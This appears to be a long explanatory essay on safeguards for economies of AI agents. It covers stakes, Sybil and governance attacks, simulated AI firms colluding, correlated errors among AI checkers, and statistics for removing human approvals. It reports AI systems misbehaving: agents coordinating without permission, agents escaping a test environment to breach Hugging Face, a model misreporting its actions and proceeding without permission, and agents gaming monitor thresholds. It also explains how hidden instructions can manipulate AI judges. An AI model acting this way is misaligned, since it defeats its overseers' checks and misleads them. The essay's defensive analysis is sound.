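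An emergency stop has to work faster than any reviewer can. In 2010, automated trading contributed to a flash crash in which US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far, and the DeepMind proposal adapts them for agents. Software would respond to warning signs by raising fees or limiting an agent's requests, and in the worst case would pause all non-essential activity until someone had investigated. The stop must also reach subcontractors. If the transcription agent has passed ten recordings to a third agent, stopping only the transcription agent would leave the third agent still using them.

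### What is in use today

Few of these parts exist outside papers, but agent registries do. The best known follows ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It defines separate registries for identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work, but it doesn't handle payments.

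By 21 October 2026, ASPERN, a website that tracks funds run by agents, had counted 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations belonging to 703,467 owners. Only 22% had a readable card, the file that describes an agent to others. Each owner is a blockchain address, which doesn't have to be linked to a legal name, and one person can hold many addresses. The registry therefore gives agents lasting identities but doesn't necessarily show who is accountable for them.

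Registration is also much more common than paid work. On Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, ASPERN counted 412,718 jobs that agents did for other agents. It puts all payments between agents to date at $1.0 million. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average payment was about $2.40. When ASPERN contacted 2,579 computers listed as hosting agents, 683 answered. The site's counts have not been independently confirmed, but they suggest that agents mostly hire one another for tiny jobs, if at all. Success at that scale is little evidence that the same arrangements would protect forty confidential interviews.

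Standards for collective decisions are at an earlier stage. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports that ERC-8436, a draft standard for how groups of agents can make decisions together, entered Ethereum's list of proposals on 14 October 2026. The draft is still open for discussion.

### When a stake deters cheating

A registry alone provides no way to punish anyone, so all three designs use stakes, which are money or tokens that participants deposit and lose if found to have broken the rules. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks. ETHOS would also require stakes from the validators who check data about agents.

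Let g be the gain from cheating, which the cheater keeps even if someone discovers it, q the probability of detection, and S the stake. On average, a cheater gains g and loses q·S. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if q·S > g, which means that

S > g/q

Suppose the transcription company can sell the recordings for $1,000 and has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter the sale, the stake must exceed $1,000/0.2 = $5,000. With a $4,000 stake, the company expects to lose $800, so it comes out $200 ahead on average. With a $6,000 stake, it expects to lose $1,200, so the sale costs it $200 on average.

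The required stake depends on the penalty and the chance of detection. If the system can also confiscate the $1,000 when it detects the sale, a stake above $4,000 is enough. If it instead takes only half the stake, the stake must exceed $10,000. Ruan and Zhang include the fraction of the stake taken in their version of the condition. Better detection lowers the required stake. At a 50% chance of detection, a stake above $2,000 is enough to deter the sale.

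The same deposit can't safely cover several jobs at once. Suppose the company takes ten such jobs with one $6,000 deposit and sells the recordings from all of them, gaining $10,000. The chance that someone detects at least one sale rises to 89%, but the expected loss is only about $5,400. AgentCity avoids this by locking a separate deposit for each task until the checks are complete.

Large stakes also cost honest agents money. If the system wrongly punishes 1% of honest jobs, an honest company with a $6,000 stake loses $60 per job on average. A company that earns $50 per job would leave the market. Raising the stakes therefore works only if the people or programs that judge breaches rarely punish honest agents.

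### When the stake is too small

The formula compares the stake with the cheater's gain, but the harm to other people may be much greater than that gain. Suppose a leak of the interviews would do $100,000 of harm. A $6,000 stake can deter a deliberate sale for $1,000, but if a leak happens anyway, the stake covers only 6% of the harm.

A small stake also gives the company too little reason to prevent accidents. Suppose better security would cost $2,000 and reduce the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. That would prevent $4,000 of expected harm, so the security is worth buying. But if the company can lose only its $6,000 stake, the security saves it at most 4% of that, or $240, so the company won't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment can't take more than the defendant has.

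If the group leader can find the owner, she or the interviewees can sue for losses the stake doesn't cover, and that threat restores some of the owner's reason to be careful. An owner known only by an anonymous address can lose no more than the stake, and can abandon a ruined reputation by registering again under a new name. The market also can't limit what outsiders will pay. If a rival offers $50,000 for the recordings, the stake would have to exceed $250,000 to deter the sale at the same rate of detection.

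Insurance can fill part of the gap. Chaffer and colleagues would make it compulsory for agents of moderate or high risk, and Tomašev and colleagues would let insurers charge more for dangerous agents. An insurer still needs to know who owns the agent and how often such agents cause harm. More simply, the group leader could reduce what the other agent can leak by removing names from the recordings or releasing five at a time. If neither is possible, she still has to decide for herself whether to release the recordings, even with a deposit in place.

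The same arithmetic applies to the people who judge disputes. In AgentCity, panel members deposit stakes that together equal the project's value. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of that value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But a criminal who could capture the entire project would still make a profit of 20% to 33% of its value. A panel member who expected to escape detection would also accept a bribe smaller than his stake.

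### False data from outside

A smart contract can confirm that a payment arrived, but it can't check whether a transcript is accurate. For that, it depends on an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to the blockchain. If the oracle reports that a fabricated transcript is accurate, the contract will pay for it.

ETHOS would use several oracles and compare their reports. This adds little if the oracles make the same errors, for example because they all get their information from the transcription company. The value of comparing reports depends on the number of independent sources, which can be much smaller than the number of oracles.

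Accurate reports can also mislead. In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used his holdings as collateral to borrow more than $100 million from Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts. The oracles had correctly reported the inflated market price. An exchange can protect itself by averaging prices over a longer period and limiting how much anyone can borrow against one token.

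For work such as transcription, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI judges decide whether the result meets the contract. They warn that someone could manipulate the judges, for example by hiding instructions in the transcript, and they want independent bodies to supply and test the judges. The group leader's agent could also compare a random sample of the transcripts with the recordings before it releases payment.

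### Many identities, one owner

One person can create many accounts and pretend to be a crowd, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The transcription company could register a hundred agents and have them write glowing reviews of one another.

AgentCity gives every agent one vote and requires a deposit at registration to make false identities expensive. Suppose 120 of the system's 200 agents vote and the deposit is $100. An attacker who registers 121 more agents can outvote them for $12,100, and can get the money back later if nobody takes action. AgentCity also prohibits any producer from capturing too much of the work. But if the software counts agents rather than owners, a company that spreads its jobs over a hundred agents will look like a competitive market.

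*Virtual Agent Economies* discusses proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems verify people through their connections to others, and one scans the iris. The credential makes false identities harder to create, although people can sell or lend theirs. But the group leader still wouldn't know whom to sue, because the credential shows only that an agent's owner is a unique person, not who that person is. The remedy is to verify legal owners and count votes, reviews and market shares by owner. This reduces privacy somewhat, so a system could keep the names sealed and disclose them only to a court or to the panel that judges breaches.

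### Concentrated votes

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, showed how fast one party can gain most of the votes. Its rules gave votes to people who deposited tokens, and an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal once it was a day old. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Depositing the borrowed funds gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass the proposal. The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $76 million after repaying the loan.

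The voting software worked as designed. A project can block this attack by counting only tokens that people held before the proposal appeared and by delaying execution after the vote. Neither measure stops a wealthy member who buys most of the votes and keeps them.

Chaffer and colleagues would give more weight to experts and to people with good reputations, whose votes are harder to buy. Someone then has to decide who counts as an expert, and early members may accumulate so much reputation that newcomers can't challenge them. AgentCity instead looks for agents that rank the options suspiciously alike. Its designers accept that it could miss small groups, or groups that cooperate only on important votes. It could also flag honest agents, because two agents built on the same AI model may rank the options almost identically, and most agents on the market rely on one of three families of models.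 Even among honest agents, this similarity would be a problem for the vote because their opinions wouldn't be independent.

### Rules that nobody can correct in time

An investment fund called The DAO had the opposite problem in 2016. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to spend it. The fund's smart contract let them withdraw their share, but it sent the money before updating their balance. On 17 June, an attacker used a program to withdraw the same money repeatedly before the contract updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

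Programmers had publicly warned about this type of flaw days earlier. But nobody had the authority to fix the contract at once, because changes needed a vote by the investors, which took two weeks. By luck, another rule prevented the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to prepare a change to the blockchain's software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change in July. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite the record and continued with the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic.

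So people outside The DAO had the final authority, even though its rules gave them none. They could use it because so much money was at stake that most of a worldwide network agreed to act. A group leader whose agent lost $1,000 to a similar flaw couldn't expect the same help.

The two cases seem to call for opposite remedies, because the DAO couldn't change its rules fast enough and Beanstalk's emergency procedure changed things too fast. A designer can resolve the conflict by separating the power to pause activity from the power to change rules or move funds. For example, any two of five named people could pause new contracts for three days, after which the pause would end unless the members renewed it. Changing the rules or transferring common funds would need a wider vote and a week's delay. If someone misused the power to pause, the members would lose three days of business instead of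 all their money.

AgentCity lets its panel both freeze operations and amend the constitution, so a delay on amendments would make it safer. But a pause can't retrieve a recording that someone has already sold, so the group leader's agent should still ask her before it releases the interviews.

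## Testing whether groups of agents keep the rules

Stakes, fines and votes protect people only if agents respond to them as the designers expect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents being tested in July 2026 coordinated with one another without permission. A designer therefore needs evidence that agents keep the rules even when they would benefit from breaking them, and that agents who check one another notice violations.

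### A market with and without penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested the first of these in a simulated market with two firms and two products. In each round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and the price of a product falls as the firms together make more of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each firm is run by an AI model told to maximise the firm's long-run profit. The model sees past prices, quantities and profits and keeps notes, but it can't send messages to its rival.

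The firms can still collude by dividing the market. Suppose each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm to make is more expensive for its rival. The price of each product is $100 minus the number of units sold. If the firms compete, they sell about 37 units of each product at $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, they sell 30 units of each at $70, and each earns $900. Buyers then pay more for fewer units, although the firms never discussed the arrangement. Either firm could earn another $100 in the short run by making some of its rival's product, so the arrangement lasts only if each firm expects the other to retaliate.

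The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on coordinating output or leaving a product to a competitor. In the third, software enforced rules with penalties. Three AI models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) ran the firms in six configurations, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

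The researchers scored each run by comparing it with how competing firms would behave. They measured how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, then combined the two measures into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 40 of 90 (44.4%) | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |
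| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 64 of 90 (71.1%) | 62 of 90 (68.9%) | 22 of 90 (24.4%) |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban brought no reliable improvement. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six configurations. If the rules had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time.

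### The governance graph

The enforced rules were set out in a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in, the events that move it between them, the penalties, and the ways to regain good standing. A firm starts as active. If its behaviour looks like collusion, it receives a warning, which costs nothing and expires. If the behaviour continues, the firm loses 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, the firm has to stop production for a few rounds. A fined firm that competes normally for two rounds can earn a credit, which reduces its fine by one level and helps it return to good standing.

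Two programs run the system. A monitor checks the public record of quantities and market shares for suspicious patterns, using fixed thresholds instead of an AI model's judgement. A controller then applies the penalty, but it can make only the moves listed in the graph, and it logs each one. Neither program changes what an active firm decides to produce. Before each round, every firm reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status, and advice on how to recover.

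A fine, like a stake, deters collusion only when the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. In the example above, each firm gains $178 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on a profit of $900 is $315, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine is above 56%. At the 100% rate, the fine is $900, so a 20% chance is enough.

The threat of penalties alone didn't stop the firms from colluding. The controller had to act at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in all. On average, the first penalty came in about the fifth round, so the firms often started to collude and then changed course. That is acceptable when a few rounds of high prices are the only harm, but the same system wouldn't stop an agent that needs only one chance to leak a confidential recording.

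The experiment also doesn't show which part of the system worked. Firms under the written ban never learned whether they were breaking it, while firms under enforced rules received regular feedback with instructions to make both products. The feedback might have helped even without the fines. A fourth regime with feedback but no fines would test this.

The monitor also used almost the same measures the researchers used to score collusion. A firm could therefore improve its score by learning what the monitor checks, for example by making just enough of its rival's product to stay under the threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms can game fixed thresholds in this way. Total profits were 16% lower with enforced rules than with no rules, which suggests a real change in the market, but fines account for some of the drop.

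People wrote the rules in this experiment, and a single controller enforced them. The firms couldn't propose a rule, vote on one or judge a breach. The result is therefore evidence for enforcement but not for decentralisation, since one company could run the same system on its own platform. It also suggests that a group leader shouldn't rely on written instructions to her agent when breaking them would help the agent reach its goal. Written instructions may work better when the agent gains nothing by ignoring them.

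### Sharing a lake

Agents also have to show restraint when they share a resource that overuse would destroy. Piatti and colleagues study this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with a simulation they built called GovSim. In one scenario, agents share a lake, and each decides every month how many tons of fish to catch. In the others, they are shepherds who share a pasture or factory owners who share the harm from pollution. The agents choose privately, then discuss the results.

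Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tons. Five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second. In the third month, the agents try to catch 60 tons and empty the lake.

According to Ruan and Zhang, the best models in the 2024 study kept the resource alive in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents, and the reason for the failures is more useful. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version in which agents read, before each catch, how much everyone can take without shrinking next month's stock. Piatti and colleagues found that this kind of prompt made the resource last longer.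 Some agents had apparently overfished because they hadn't worked out the consequences, and telling such agents the safe limit is simpler than fining them.

Tests should measure more than whether the stock survives. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim with newer models and varies the relationships between agents. It tracks total catch, inequality and overuse as well as survival. These measures can conflict. Agents that never fish keep the lake full but gain nothing from it. One agent could also take 46 tons a month while the other four take one ton each, and the lake would still recover.

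Penalties seem to help here too. In experiments that Ruan and Zhang summarise, the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of people a shared resource. The groups achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and punish one another under rules they had set themselves. In Dante's 2025 replication with five AI agents, the agents achieved 100% when they had both agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk. This fits the market experiment, where a rule without a penalty had little effect.

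Ostrom also found that people obey rules they made themselves more than identical rules that someone else imposes. If the same were true of AI agents, that would be a good reason to let them write rules. AgentCity, the design in which agents legislate, is supposed to test this, but the April 2026 version of Ruan and Zhang's paper contains no results from the main experiment. It reports only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the simulation works.

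The planned experiment has 200 agents and 200 rounds. Halfway through, Ruan and Zhang will simultaneously add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most trusted original agents and declare one finished piece of work a failure. They have published in advance what would count against their predictions. For example, they expect agents without governance to complete less than 40% of a project's milestones, and will consider governance unnecessary if those agents complete more than 60%.

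Even if the experiment succeeds, it can't show whether real people would judge breaches well, because a program will stand in for the human panel. The five agents that try to rig a vote will all submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy as possible to detect. In the comparison meant to show that agents obey their own rules, one group writes rules that software enforces, while the other has fixed rules in its instructions. If the first group complies more, enforcement alone could explain it.

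### How many liars a group can tolerate

Ruan and Zhang also plan to run AgentCity with as few as 50 agents. At that size, 23 of the 65 members would be working against the rest after the hostile agents arrive. This is just over a third, and Ruan and Zhang warn that the design's guarantees no longer hold above a third.

The one-third limit comes from a classical problem in computer science, in which members of a group must agree on a decision although some of them may fail in any way, including by telling different members different things. Computer scientists call such faulty members Byzantine. In the early 1980s, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. For example, it needs at least four members to tolerate one, seven to tolerate two, and 70 to tolerate 23.

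A group needs at least four agents to tolerate one liar. Suppose agent A tells agents B and C whether to release a set of recordings. B hears "release" from A, but C claims that A said "hold". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. With a fourth agent, D, the three recipients can share what A told each of them. If A is honest and C is lying, B hears "release" from both A and D and can outvote C. If A is the liar, B, C and D all have the same three reports, so they can at least reach the same decision.

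This limit assumes that members can't prove what someone else told them. If A had to sign its messages with a signature nobody could forge, C could show B the signed order to hold. Signatures let a smaller group tolerate the same number of faulty members, provided that messages arrive within a known time. If a message can be delayed indefinitely, nobody can tell a silent member from a slow connection, and the group again needs 3f + 1 members.

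A group can also agree on a wrong decision. The theorem guarantees that honest members reach the same answer, and that they follow A if A is honest. If A honestly believes that a fraudster is a journalist, the honest members will all agree to send him the recordings.

### Robots that check one another

Experiments with robot swarms show that a group can agree and still be wrong. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that work together without a central controller. Its size protects it only against failures that don't influence other robots, according to *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*. A robot that sends false readings can mislead the whole group.

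In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) simulated 20 robots that had to estimate what share of a floor was white. The correct answer was 75%, but up to seven faulty robots always reported zero. They compared three ways of combining the reports. In the simplest, each robot averaged its estimate with its neighbours'. In the second, each robot discarded the most extreme values it received before averaging. In the third, the robots sent their readings to a smart contract on a blockchain they maintained themselves.

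The smart contract required a deposit of 40 tokens with each reading. After 20 readings, it accepted those within 20 percentage points of its running average and divided all the deposits among the robots that had sent the accepted readings. If it accepted 16 readings, for example, each earned 50 tokens and the other four lost their deposits. A robot that kept sending bad readings would eventually have too few tokens to send another.

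With simple averaging, one faulty robot out of 20 made the others' estimates more than 10 percentage points worse. Discarding extreme values worked with up to about three faulty robots. The smart contract was largely unaffected even by seven faulty robots, but with none it was slower than simple averaging and sometimes less accurate.

In another test, the swarm had to decide for itself when it had reached an answer. With seven faulty robots, every robot still settled on the same number, but that number was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Seven out of 20 is more than a third, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the faulty robots lied about the floor while still following the rules of the blockchain. The test challenged the accuracy of the robots' decision more than their ability to agree.

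The 2020 experiment had a fixed set of robots. In an open swarm, where robots come and go, a fixed limit on acceptable readings can exclude honest ones. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which Strobel co-wrote, showed this with a contract that accepted only readings within 10 percentage points of the average. The floor was 25% white, but half of the original eight robots were faulty and reported zero. They pulled the average down so far that the contract rejected honest readings, and honest newcomers couldn't correct it. A robot designed to cheat could avoid rejection by always reporting a value 9 points below the average.

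Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots vote on whom to expel. Each robot uses its own method to list the others that look faulty, and the others can't see that method, so a faulty robot has no published threshold to stay under. If at least half of the submitted lists name the same robot, the smart contract removes it. A newcomer can't vote until it has supplied a set number of valid readings.

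This probation period made a large difference. In one simulation, faulty robots kept joining a healthy swarm of 12, with two more arriving each time the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers could vote after one valid reading, the faulty ones voted out the honest robots and took over. When newcomers needed ten valid readings, faulty robots still made up as much as 80% of the swarm at times, but the voters could expel them. The share of faulty robots fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding them.

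The researchers ran each setting ten times in simulation. They also ran a smaller version once per setting, starting with eight robots, and the numbers of robots followed a similar pattern. The swarm expelled some honest robots and missed some faulty ones, especially those that stayed close to the average.

Unlike the market experiment, this one provides evidence for decentralised enforcement, because the robots themselves decided whom to expel. But the designers fixed the required majority, the voting period and the probation rule, and the robots couldn't change them. The task also suited a vote because each robot could inspect the floor itself, so each vote drew on separate evidence. By contrast, agents that check an email usually all read the same text, often with similar models.

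### Five checkers with a shared weakness

Suppose the group leader has five agents check every outgoing message, and the software blocks a message if at least three object. Each checker misses 10% of harmful messages, so a harmful message gets through if three or more checkers miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The majority therefore misses 0.86% of harmful messages, less than a tenth as many as one checker.

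Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have the same cause. For example, all five checkers might trust any message whose sender claims to have the university's permission. All five then miss the same 2% of harmful messages. Each checker independently misses about 8.2% of the other 98%, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The majority misses the shared 2% plus about 0.5% from independent errors, or about 2.5% in total, which is almost three times the rate for independent checkers.

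| Number of checkers | Majority misses, independent errors | Majority misses, one-fifth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

Adding checkers can't bring the miss rate below 2%, because they all miss the same harmful messages. A stricter voting rule can't either. If one objection were enough to block a message, five independent checkers would miss only one harmful message in 100,000, but checkers with the shared weakness would still miss 2%. The stricter rule would also block more harmless messages. If each checker independently objected to 2% of them, the five together would block almost 10%.

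Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

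The versions failed on only about 0.07% of cases on average. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. The teams had worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult. The experiment covered one small program, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to other systems. But it shows that having separate teams write the versions doesn't guarantee independent errors.

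### Shared errors in language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

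Buying models from different companies makes their errors only a little less similar. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that replaces all its checkers with better models may therefore get checkers that make fewer but more similar errors.

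Separate owners don't solve this problem either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, while independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But when one model underrates an applicant, applying to other firms helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

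These figures show how often models make the same mistake, but a checker that can only allow or block has just one way to miss a harmful message. What matters then is how often checkers fail on the same message. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula from Kohli that converts the average correlation between checkers' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent checkers:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

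Here k is the actual number of checkers. All k count in full if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but they count as one if they always fail together (φ = 1). In the example above, φ is about 0.18, so the five checkers are equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones. This fits the table, where three independent checkers miss 2.8% by majority vote and the five with a shared weakness miss 2.5%.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI models that judged other models' answers had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about two.

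A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that answered correctly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found that the best judge beat the panel, and that established ways of combining the votes didn't close the gap that shared errors caused.

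These tests cover exam questions and quality judgements, so errors may be more or less correlated among agents that check payments or emails. The tests show that an organisation can't assume its checkers make independent errors just because they have different names. It should compare the panel with its best single checker before it pays for the others.

### Making the checks different

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate shared errors. It works better to give the checks different evidence or make them work in different ways. To protect unpublished results, the group leader could use an AI checker to read each message, an ordinary program to look for passages copied from her draft papers, and a second program to compare the recipient with a list of co-authors. The programs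 would miss a clever paraphrase, but a message's claim to have the university's permission wouldn't change their results.

Cost may limit how often the different check can run. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* mentions a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo in which software that tests logical statements runs only when five AI models split three to two. This is efficient for ordinary errors, because one more vote is most likely to change the result when the panel is divided. But models that share a weakness tend to agree unanimously on a wrong answer, and then the check never runs. The group leader should therefore also apply it to a random sample of the messages that all her checkers approve.

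A person can also be the check that differs from the others, although Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that the automatic classifier had missed. Someone who reads the same text as five AI checkers and is convinced by the same claim of permission adds little, but would add much more by phoning the university to check the claim.

An organisation can also look for shared weaknesses by planting harmful messages and recording which checkers miss each one. If five checkers each miss 10% of messages independently, the chance that all five miss a given message is one in 100,000, so a test with 1,000 planted messages should almost certainly produce no unanimous misses. With the shared weakness from the example, it should produce about 20. A few unanimous misses are therefore strong evidence of a common cause, and reading those messages may reveal what it is. The planted messages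 need to come from several people who would try to deceive the checkers in different ways, because a test that uses only one trick can't reveal weaknesses to other tricks.

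## How much evidence is needed to remove an approval

Planted messages show how often checkers miss harm. Before the group leader stops approving a kind of action, she also needs to know how often her agent does harm. Usually the only evidence of this is a run of actions that went well.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has taken n actions of one kind and none did harm. Its true rate of harm, p, may still be above zero, because luck can hide a small rate. If the actions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

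p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, an organisation that has seen an agent take 3,000 actions without harm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of its actions are harmful. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 harmless actions in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. But at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would still do harm about ten times a day.

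The rule also gives the number of actions a record needs to cover. In the earlier example of a $50,000 loss, an attentive reviewer was no longer worth the cost once fewer than one action in 4,500 was harmful. To show that the rate is that low, an organisation would need a record of about 13,500 actions with none harmful. If one is harmful, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the requirement rises to about 21,000 actions.

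Restarting the count after each failure doesn't solve this problem. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 actions has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 actions without harm on any one attempt, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Restarting the count is fair only if someone has fixed the cause of the failure.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss harmful actions. If they notice only a share h of them, and nothing else would reveal the rest, the limit becomes 3/(n·h). The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, 3,000 approvals without a refusal support only the claim that fewer than about one action in 136 is harmful, which allows up to 74 harmful actions a day instead of ten.

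Mixing different kinds of action hides the same problem. If 2,970 of the 3,000 actions were meeting bookings and 30 were payments, the record provides a lot of evidence about bookings, but up to one payment in ten could still be harmful.

### Harms too rare to count

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The comparison used the US rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

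That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Engineers would have replaced the software tested in the early miles long before either test ended.

Software agents build up a record faster than cars do, but still too slowly to show that the worst harms are rare enough. A company that tolerates one destroyed database per 10 million commands needs a record of 30 million commands without one, which takes more than eight years at 10,000 commands a day.

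Engineers can use simulation to run more trials and focus on difficult cases. They can test an agent on 10,000 forged invoices in an afternoon, although the results apply to real work only if real forgeries resemble the simulated ones. They can also replay real events. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the activity of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the point when they had breached Hugging Face. This shows that the monitoring can catch that attack. It is weaker evidence that the monitoring can catch attacks nobody has seen yet, since OpenAI expanded the system with this one in mind.

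Near misses are more common than disasters, so an organisation can count them sooner. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database once in 2,000 commands, and a separate program stops all but one in 1,000 attempts. The agent would then destroy a database about once in 2 million commands. A record of 20,000 commands should contain about ten attempts, enough to estimate roughly how often the agent tries. Engineers can measure how often the program fails to stop an attempt by planting attempts of their own. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the program is no worse at stopping the agent's real attempts than the planted ones.

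An organisation can use this evidence only if it records attempts as well as damage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says OpenAI should treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for tactical reasons.

A formal proof doesn't rely on counting cases, because it covers every possible input. For example, an engineer might prove that a payment program never pays out more than $500 a day, whatever the agent requests. The proof wouldn't show that the payments are sensible. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, so proof is more useful for checking the limits placed on an agent than for checking its judgement.

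### When a clean record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. A new version of the model can break that assumption even if it is better at most tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. According to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in The Wall Street Journal (via thezvi), the new version was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue without asking permission. A customer with a long clean record from the older model would have had no warning of either change.

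Longer tasks can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the range and length of the tasks a model will do.

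New tools and surroundings raise similar doubts. An agent that has only read a calendar has no record of changing one. An agent that pays bills correctly in one department may fail in another where two suppliers have almost the same name.

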